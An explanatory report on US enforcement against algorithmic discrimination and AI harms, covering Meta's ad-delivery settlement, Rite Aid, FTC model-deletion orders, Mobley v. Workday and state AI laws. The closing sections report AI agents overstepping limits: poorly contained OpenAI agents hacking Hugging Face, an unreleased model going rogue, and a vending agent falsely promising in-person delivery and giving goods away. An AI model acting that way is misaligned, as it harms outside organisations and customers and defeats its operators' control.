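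HUD's fair housing office filed a complaint against Meta, then called Facebook, on August 13, 2018, and HUD issued a charge of discrimination on March 28, 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the case. The law gave the Justice Department 30 days to sue, but the two sides agreed to extend the deadline while they negotiated, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). The department sued and settled on the same day, June 21, 2022, more than three years after the charge. In the meantime, Meta had limited advertisers' targeting options under a separate settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but its delivery software still determined who saw each advertisement.

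Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users who resembled their existing customers, and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System by the end of 2022. If the government found the system inadequate, the settlement would lapse and the case would go to court. That threat probably mattered more to Meta than the civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department described as the legal maximum. PBS reported Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, which is equivalent to $115,054 every 18 seconds.

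### How the system changes an audience

The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment to everyone in a city. Women account for 55% of this audience's views of all advertisements over the past 30 days, but 70% of the views of the landlord's advertisement. Men account for the other 45% and 30%. The variance is half the sum of the two differences, or 15%, which is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

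Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and ZIP codes. It adds random noise to the racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

The system reduces the variance by changing the landlord's bid. Whenever a user opens Facebook, advertisements compete in an auction. An advertisement's score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality rating. If the landlord bids 2, the estimated chance is 0.02 and the quality rating is 0.01, the advertisement scores 0.05 and loses to a rival with 0.06. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.5, the score rises to 0.07 and the user sees the advertisement for the apartment.

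The part of the system that adjusts bids doesn't receive the user's race or sex. It gets the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would shrink the gap. The landlord doesn't find out that the bid changed.

### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets for the share of housing advertisements with a variance of no more than 10% and the share with a variance of no more than 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. These figures cover advertisements with more than 1,000 views and come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its October 2024 report.

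| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, and Guidehouse also confirmed its compliance in the three reporting periods in between. But in the latest results, about one in seven of these advertisements still had a racial variance above 10%.

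Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months it recalculated Meta's results, and in both of these reports its figures matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse began with totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so the match would not reveal any errors in those totals.

Guidehouse repeated Meta's arithmetic and also ran an invented set of users and advertisements through Meta's process. In one such test, the noise Meta adds to protect privacy reduced the share of advertisements with a variance of 5% or less from 54.2% to 32.9%. The noise therefore probably made Meta's results look worse than they were.

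The settlement was lenient about missed targets and set no fine for them. Meta would have had to explain a miss and how it would fix the problem. After two missed periods in a row, or eight months, either side could have started a formal dispute, but the government would have had to allow 60 days for talks before going to court.

### An independent test

Two years into the system's operation, Imana, Shen and colleagues tested it by buying advertisements (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labeled one in each pair as housing so that Meta would apply the system to it. They advertised things like golf and hair products because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements.

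The system worked by the settlement's own measure. It reduced the racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The results for sex were less impressive, because the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs (83%), close to the final target of 84.5%. Six advertisements can't represent the whole housing market, but if ordinary housing advertisements behave similarly, Meta had to do little to meet the target for sex.

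Alongside this improvement, advertisements under the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups compared saw the advertisement less. A renter gains nothing from equal treatment if everyone sees fewer apartments. The researchers found that another method, which splits an advertisement's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

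The parties to the settlement counted views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have had no variance. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that such orders should count the people reached and forbid companies from meeting a target by showing the advertisement to fewer people. Each advertisement also counted equally toward the targets, whatever its size. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could have exempted the largest 19% of advertisements, which had 79% of all views, and still met the 81% target for race. They did not find that Meta had done so.

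The most useful result for other agencies concerns advertisements the settlement didn't cover. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta had said it would extend the system to employment and credit. Black users accounted for 43% to 44% of the hair product advertisement's views when the researchers labeled it as housing, but 55% to 60% when they labeled it as employment or credit, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. This was one advertisement run three times, but it suggests that Meta did much less where no court could enforce a numerical target.

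### The end of the settlement

The settlement's four-year term was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's page for the case lists no extension and no reviewer's report after the fifth, from late 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so there may be later reports elsewhere.

The government took nearly four and a half years to get from its complaint to a working system, which the court was to oversee for less than three and a half years. Unless the parties extended the term, the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep using the system. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's advertisements, but the government would have to bring a new case to enforce it, and both HUD and the Justice Department have since retreated from disparate-impact claims.

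### Rite Aid and the five-year ban

A ban is easier to check than a target because an investigator only has to find out whether the company still uses the technology. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security or surveillance.

The FTC alleged that the drugstore chain used such a system in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. Staff added photographs of suspected shoplifters to a database, and many of the photographs were blurry. The software alerted employees when a customer's face seemed to match one. Employees then followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person at more than 130 stores across the country.

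According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, keep poor images out of the database, adequately train employees to recognize false matches, or track how often false matches occurred. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot program in a limited number of stores.

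The order came 11 years after Rite Aid began using the system and more than three years after it stopped. It gave no money to customers who had been wrongly searched. Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same. If Rite Aid used another biometric security system, it would have to test the system and notify customers entered in the database.

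Those conditions could have protected future customers, but Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled. It closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban. Other retailers may still have taken the order as a warning and learned from it what the FTC considers reasonable testing.

### Orders to delete models

A company that deletes unlawfully obtained photographs can keep most of their value if it has already trained a model on them. The FTC addressed this in 2019 by ordering Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had used Facebook data to profile voters, to destroy algorithms derived from the data. The better-known example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had turned on facial recognition for most users without asking, kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts,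 and used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition that it sold to other businesses.

Everalbum had to delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' photographs. Similar orders followed against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over children's data, and against Ring, the maker of doorbell cameras, over customers' videos.

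Model deletion orders suit small models trained for a single purpose. The company identifies which models used the data, deletes them and trains replacements on data it may lawfully use. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer facial recognition model trained without photographs from users of its Ever app.

Choosing a remedy is much harder for a large general-purpose model. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a chatbot's model on 10 trillion words, and 100 million of those words come from children's conversations that the developer kept unlawfully. Those conversations make up 0.001% of the text, and a proportional share of the training cost would be $1,000. A judge might reasonably refuse to order the whole model destroyed, especially if hospitals and schools use it. But a $1,000 penalty would encourage the developer to collect data first and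 wait for the FTC to object.

The developer can't simply remove the children's words from the finished model, because training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and most of those numbers reflect many different texts. If the children's conversations were used only in a late stage of training, the developer could retrain from a version saved before that stage. If they were mixed in from the start, it would have to retrain the model from scratch.

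In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed that a developer divide its data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' answers. The developer would then have to retrain only the models that used the unlawful data. That could work for a hiring tool, but developers of the largest models would lose much of the benefit of training one model on everything. Other methods adjust a finished model until it no longer reproduces certain material. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that a little further training on unrelated examples could restore much of what a model had supposedly lost. An assessor who checked only the model's answers might therefore certify a deletion that had not really happened.

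A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can delete only its own copy. Other companies may have built products on the model or trained their own models on its answers, and the order against the developer wouldn't bind them. Developers release new models every few months, so an order that took as long as Rite Aid's would probably apply to a model that nobody used anymore.

The FTC would do better to demand deletion while a model is still in development and to require developers to record which data went into each version. For a finished general-purpose model, a payment based on what the company gained from the unlawful data might be more realistic than deletion, although in 2021 the FTC lost its simplest way to obtain money.

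### Facebook's two privacy orders

In its 2012 order against Facebook, the FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook paid nothing, but it promised not to mislead users about privacy, to get their consent before overriding their settings, and to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years.

Within three years of Facebook's settlement with the FTC, an academic researcher's personality quiz had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Only about 270,000 people had installed it, but Facebook let apps gather information about a user's friends too. The researcher passed the data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, but its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, still found its privacy controls effective for the two years ending in February 2017. The FTC opened its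 investigation in March 2018, after newspapers reported what had happened.

PwC assessed whether Facebook's privacy program worked as the company described it. An assessor can approve such a program without asking what a particular app did with the data it collected. Facebook also chose and paid PwC, so PwC had little reason to look for problems Facebook hadn't mentioned.

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook made the company's second case far more expensive. The FTC can seek penalties when a company violates an order, but generally not for a first violation of Section 5. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC's previous largest penalty for an order violation was $22.5 million, from Google in 2012.

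Even a penalty of that size may not deter a company that doubts it will get caught. Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion from a deceptive practice and puts its chance of getting caught at 20%. An order with a likely fine of $5 billion for a violation raises the expected fine from zero to $1 billion, but the practice is still profitable. The chance of getting caught would have to exceed 40% before the company expected to lose money, so the assessor's role in detecting violations matters as much as the fine.

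The 2019 settlement, which a court approved in 2020, was meant to fix the monitoring. It gave the FTC a say in choosing the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on management's statements. Facebook's board had to form an independent privacy committee, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally. Two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the deal. Chopra argued that it did not change the business model that gave Facebook a reason to violate users' privacy.

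The new assessor found gaps in the privacy program. In May 2023 the FTC cited those gaps, accused Meta of breaking its promises again, and proposed to bar it from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta filed an 847-page reply in April 2024 (Meta, 2024). The company has also argued that a federal court in Washington, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. A tougher order can therefore give a company with good lawyers more to dispute.

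Some states can fine a company for its first violation. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 43.9 million violations through 26 statements about Facebook made between 2010 and 2021 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses New Mexico Facebook trial as jury finds 43.9 million violations*). The resulting penalty was $25 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*), or about $570 per violation. The total was five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country.

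### An auditor with access to the company

In August 2026, a group of states reached a settlement with Meta, worth about $17 billion, over teenagers' use of social media. The settlement gives an independent auditor much more access than Guidehouse had. The auditor can examine the company's data, systems and records and question its staff, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of state attorneys general, and the public gets summaries. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key part of the settlement, though nobody thinks the arrangement is perfect.

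An auditor with that access could have checked the totals that Guidehouse had to accept from Meta, or asked Facebook's engineers in 2016 what the quiz app had collected. But EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the auditing lasts five years, while most of Meta's duties under the settlement last ten. During the second five years, the states will have to find violations themselves.

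## Private lawsuits, states and cities

Workers whose disparate-impact charges the EEOC closed in 2025 could still sue, but each had 90 days to find a lawyer willing to take a claim the government had just dropped. Private plaintiffs, states and cities have made up part of the shortfall in federal enforcement by bringing their own cases, mostly where people could already see the harm.

Private lawyers were bringing most employment discrimination cases long before the recent cuts. Workers file well over 10,000 such suits in federal court in a typical year, more than 100 times the 94 merits suits the EEOC filed in fiscal 2025. Most of these private suits concern one worker's treatment by one employer. *Mobley v. Workday* is the private suit that has gone furthest against a maker of hiring software.

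### The claim against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that every one of them turned him down. He sent one application to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

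Mobley suspected software because of the number of rejections and the hour at which some arrived. Elena, who applied for one job, would have had much less evidence. Mobley filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023.

That choice raised a legal problem because federal law bans discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show how the statutes covered Workday, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley filed a new version, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting it, which argued that Workday functions as an employment agency because its software rejects or advances applicants before the employer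 considers them. Seyfarth called the EEOC's position on vendor liability novel.

Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the suit continue on the theory that it was an agent of employers. She explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that an employment agency finds workers for employers, and that Mobley had not shown that Workday did that. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and other courts had held outside firms liable when employers handed them a traditional function, such as running a pension plan. Lin thought that deciding which applicants get an interview was also a traditional function of employers, whether a person or a program performed it.

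She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly programs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, which means nobody would be liable if the vendor weren't.

For this ruling, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, including that the software took part in decisions and did more than apply each employer's criteria. Workday can still dispute them with evidence. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so Mobley's remaining federal claims all depend on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC has since stopped pursuing such claims and deleted the guidance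 it had cited in Mobley's favor. Only private plaintiffs and states are now willing to enforce disparate impact, the theory behind the country's leading case on AI hiring.

### The age claim and its 15,000 members

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified Mobley's age claim as a collective action, which people join by opting in. Workday argued that the applicants' situations differed too much. Lin found them "alike in the central way that matters", because Workday's recommendation system had allegedly ranked them all. In July she expanded the group to include people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired in 2024.

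Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) described a collective of possibly millions of applicants. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites court filings that count about 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's software. That figure overstates how many people the AI features could have harmed, because it counts applications, and Mobley alone sent more than 100. It also doesn't show how many of the rejections involved an AI score.

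The court approved a plan for notifying applicants in December 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined the case. By comparison, the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup covered a little over 200. Most applicants don't file charges because they don't know that software may have ranked them, and the notices tell them this.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective, arguing that for the overwhelming majority of members there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each member must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by those features, and applicants can find out whether they were only through the companies' records.

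Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any group of applicants will report mostly rejections, whichever employers they apply to. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made about 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

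Comparing the two sets of employers could instead provide a useful test. If applicants over 40 did 10% worse than younger ones at the employers without the features and 30% worse at those with them, the features would be a likely cause, provided the employers were otherwise similar. If the gap was 10% at both, Workday would have a good defense. Nobody has made this comparison, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages. Their expert did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

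### What discovery has produced

A plaintiff whose lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss can demand evidence from the other side, a process called discovery. In October 2025 Workday gave Mobley's lawyers a list of its customers. Mobley had won a public ruling that a software vendor could be liable as an agent, and a court-approved notice to the vendor's rejected applicants. No EEOC case had produced either. He has had less success obtaining the evidence that would show whether the software discriminates.

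On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the results, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned its bias testing. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to give up the protection.

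There is a reasonable argument for that rule, since a company that had to disclose every bad result might stop testing. But the rule also lets a vendor reassure customers that it tests its products while withholding the results from the people screened out by them. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a firm that defends employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. The privilege would generally apply against an EEOC subpoena too.

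Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its data, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes, so Workday had no right to demand it. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers, but some employers that received subpoenas told them to ask Workday.

The plaintiffs did win one set of records. Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, including its EEO-1 reports, because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. These reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, although they leave out rejected applicants. If the EEOC stops collecting EEO-1 reports, later plaintiffs may not be able to get even these records.

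### Years without a verdict

Workday has also challenged the legal basis of the age claim, arguing in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held (HR Dive covered the argument). Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The company can raise it again after a final judgment, so the 15,000 members could win at trial but lose on appeal.

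Three other plaintiffs have joined Mobley with their own claims, some under California law. In June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed even for people who live and sought work outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that she also kept a claim that the software uses signs of medical leave or treatment as a proxy for disability. The state-law ruling may matter more than the age claim. If it stands, applicants across the country can use California's civil rights law against a vendor based there, whatever happens to federal disparate-impact law.

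The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposes this because the three disputed features came from two companies, used different training data, and were configured by each customer. Such differences make any case against a vendor difficult. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools consider only qualifications. Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027, nearly six years after Mobley went to the EEOC. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

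### Cost, arbitration and missing rights to sue

Private lawyers usually take discrimination cases for a fee they earn only if they win or settle, and they have to pay for experts and document review in the meantime. In January 2026, two days before the plaintiffs' main motion was due, Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers meant to spend what the case required. She wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Workday's evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had not subpoenaed any customers in the three months since they received the list, and they appeared not to have downloaded whole volumes of Workday's documents. Workday was also still producing documents, and Lin moved the deadline. The plaintiffs filed the motion eight months after the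 original due date.

An agency with a statistician on staff and the power to subpoena employers might have moved faster, though the EEOC spent 14 years on its case against Sears. The main difference is that a small law firm may not survive if it spends $2 million on a case and loses, while the EEOC would still receive its appropriation the next year.

Arbitration keeps many other cases out of court. More than half of nonunion private-sector workers had signed agreements to take disputes with their employer to a private arbitrator, according to a 2018 estimate by Alexander Colvin for the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank. The same year, the Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* that employers can use these agreements to ban group claims. Some employers now include an arbitration agreement in the job application.

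If the hotel chain's model had treated both groups equally, 80 more Black applicants would have had interviews. If each of their claims is worth $5,000 and an expert costs $50,000, the 80 could hire one together and still have $350,000 left. No applicant could afford an expert alone, so an arbitration agreement that bans group claims ends the case without anyone deciding whether the model was lawful.

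An arbitration agreement between a worker and an employer does not bind the EEOC. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the agency can sue on behalf of a worker who agreed to arbitrate, because the agency is not a party to the agreement. State attorneys general can usually sue for the same reason. Public enforcement is hardest to replace where arbitration is most common, but the EEOC brings too few cases to make up for many of those that arbitration prevents.

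Some laws give individuals no right to sue. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, for example, so a customer misled by a chatbot's maker must sue under another law. Every state has its own ban on deceptive practices and most let consumers sue, but a customer who lost $60 has little reason to. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law gives people more reason to sue. If a company collects their face or fingerprint data without authorization, they can seek damages of $1,000 or $5,000 without proving financial loss. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million. Those plaintiffs had to show that the company collected the data without proper consent, which is much easier than showing that a model is biased.

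### Massachusetts and Texas

State attorneys general can sue without a client, a contingency fee or a certified class. They have reached at least two settlements using laws that predate modern AI.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell. Campbell alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Two nurses with the same salary and debts could get different scores because students from one's college had defaulted more often. Campbell also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, and that it failed to test its models for fair lending problems. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop the disputed practices, test its models, keep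 an inventory of its algorithms and report to the attorney general.

The Earnest case resembles the work CFPB examiners were doing six months earlier, except that Massachusetts named the company and published the terms. The case also relied partly on disparate impact in lending, which the CFPB has since begun removing from its regulations. Massachusetts can still use its own consumer protection law, but a state without a strong one may find a similar case harder to bring.

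The Texas case concerned an accuracy claim by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning the rate at which the product made serious invented statements. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Under a five-year settlement reached in September 2024, Pieces has to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, and tell customers about harmful uses of its products. It paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

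Asking the company how it had measured the rate took much less work than measuring it again. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Texas could instead check whether the company's evidence supported its claim, as the FTC did in its DoNotPay case.

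The largest state actions of 2026, New Mexico's case over Facebook and the multistate settlement over teenagers' use of social media, were both against Meta. They show that states can pursue a case against a company of that size. But they concerned a famous product whose harms parents, reporters and former employees had described for years, so they aren't evidence that states can examine a scoring model.

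### Colorado, California and Illinois

Some states have also written new duties for AI systems. Colorado's 2024 act, the broadest, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It also required most deployers to assess their systems every year. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and have since revised it, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to what companies must do.

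California applied its existing employment discrimination law to automated systems through regulations that took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, which would help an investigator learn how a model scored someone two years earlier. The state's Civil Rights Department enforces the law, and workers can sue after filing a complaint with the department. The California Privacy Protection Agency has written separate rules on automated decisions that use personal data, and companies have until January 2027 to comply with most of them.

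Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. If the hotel chain's model had marked down applicants in Chicago by ZIP code, an investigator might have had a case without a validation study or a search for alternatives. The state's Department of Human Rights investigates complaints, and workers can eventually take their complaints to court.

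All three states gave this work to offices that already had other duties. The Illinois and California civil rights agencies also share charges with the EEOC, and state and local agencies were expected to need about two years to clear their share of the pending charges. A government can pass a good rule and still find few violations, as New York City did when it received two complaints in two years under its hiring software law.

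### One national rule or many enforcers

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress want to limit these state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The same order led to the FTC's proposed policy statement, in which the agency claims that some state rules force companies to deceive their customers.

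A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but a court challenge to the law can use up a state's enforcement capacity even if the state wins. If an attorney general has 12 lawyers for technology cases and four spend a year defending the state's AI law, only eight are left that year to enforce it and other technology laws.

Supporters of a single national rule have a serious argument about cost. A vendor sells much the same model in every state. If notices, tests and records cost it $50,000 a year per state, complying with 20 different state laws would cost $1 million a year, which Workday could easily afford but a company with 15 employees might not survive. A large state can also end up setting policy for the others. Lin's ruling on California law is an example, since an employer in Ohio may buy software that has to meet requirements set by California's legislature, which Ohioans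 don't elect.

Different rules don't always conflict, however. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires proof of intent to discriminate, while Illinois law applies a test based on effects. A vendor can obey both by meeting the Illinois standard everywhere. The rules conflict only if one government requires what another forbids. The FTC's theory would do more to create such a conflict than the state laws have.

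The argument for having many enforcers is that they don't all fail at once. A president can now replace the leaders of the main federal agencies and change what they enforce within months, but has no such power over the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Texas, who belong to different parties and have both brought AI cases. But relying on states makes protection depend on where a person lives. A settlement in Massachusetts does little for an applicant in a state with no AI law and an uninterested attorney general.

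Congress could set a single national rule for AI and let states help enforce it. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the FTC writes a national rule and state attorneys general can also sue companies that break it. A similar law for AI would address most of the complaint about cost and still use the states' lawyers for enforcement. It would not help much if the national rule were weak, and the two sides disagree about what the rule should require at least as much as about who should write it.

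A federal ban limited to AI-specific state laws would still let Massachusetts and Texas bring the same cases again, because they relied on general consumer protection laws. But it would remove the requirements to notify applicants and keep a model's records. Without those requirements, an attorney general would hear mainly from people who, like Mobley, had already guessed that a machine was rejecting them.

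## Investigating general-purpose models and agents

A scoring model like the hotel chain's does one job, so an investigator knows what to measure. An agent built on a general-purpose model may do a different job at every company that uses it. In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small vending machine in its office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent found drinks that employees wanted, but also sold metal cubes below cost and told people it would deliver goods in person. A later version did much better in the same office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

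An investigator who tested the later version only at Anthropic would have concluded that it worked. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes that a deployed system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that each firm involved has a distinct role. US investigators make similar assumptions when they ask an employer for its model, pass marks and applicant records. But an agent may rely on a search engine, a payment service and another company's agent, and a change to any of them can alter what the agent does.

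A chatbot's answers also vary. Suppose a furniture retailer's agent misstates the returns policy in one of every 200 conversations about returns. An investigator who asks about returns 100 times has only about a 39% chance of seeing the mistake, and would need to ask roughly 600 times for a 95% chance. The developer may also replace the model long before an investigation ends, since a typical EEOC investigation takes 10 months.

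The retailer holds the records of those conversations, the developer holds the model and its test results, and a customer might have a screenshot.

### The companion chatbot orders

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on chatbots that people, especially children, may treat as friends. The agency asked how the companies make money from user engagement, approve chatbot characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce their own age limits. In a statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said she expected the answers to show how long each age group spent with the chatbots and how often conversations turned sexual.

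The commission voted 3 to 0 to issue the orders under Section 6(b), its power to study an industry. DLA Piper (2025) explains that a company can ask the agency to narrow or cancel such an order, and that the process usually ends in a staff report. The answers are not meant for use in enforcement, so if a company admitted that its age checks missed half of all 12-year-olds, the FTC would have to open an investigation and ask again. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote in another statement published by the FTC that the agency should not hesitate to act if later inquiries found violations.

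Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June 2026 that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year", at least 15 months after the orders. That is quick for the FTC, which he said usually takes about five years. He had chosen only a few firms because he did not want the report to describe an industry that had since changed. The industry may have changed already. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a personal blog, that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that a would-be buyer has bid $10 million for its app together with the records of users' conversations.

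Ferguson wanted to understand the market before suing anyone in it, telling MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." By then, people had already brought at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In October, a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

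Ferguson's caution has some merit, since a badly chosen first case can set a bad precedent. But the FTC could have studied the industry and investigated the most serious complaints at the same time. An investigation would also have produced evidence the agency could use in court.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC took a harder line after AI agents attacked other organizations' computers. In late summer 2026, poorly contained OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and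 OpenAI over safety incidents* that the inquiry began in the summer.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, its version of subpoenas, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organizations later.

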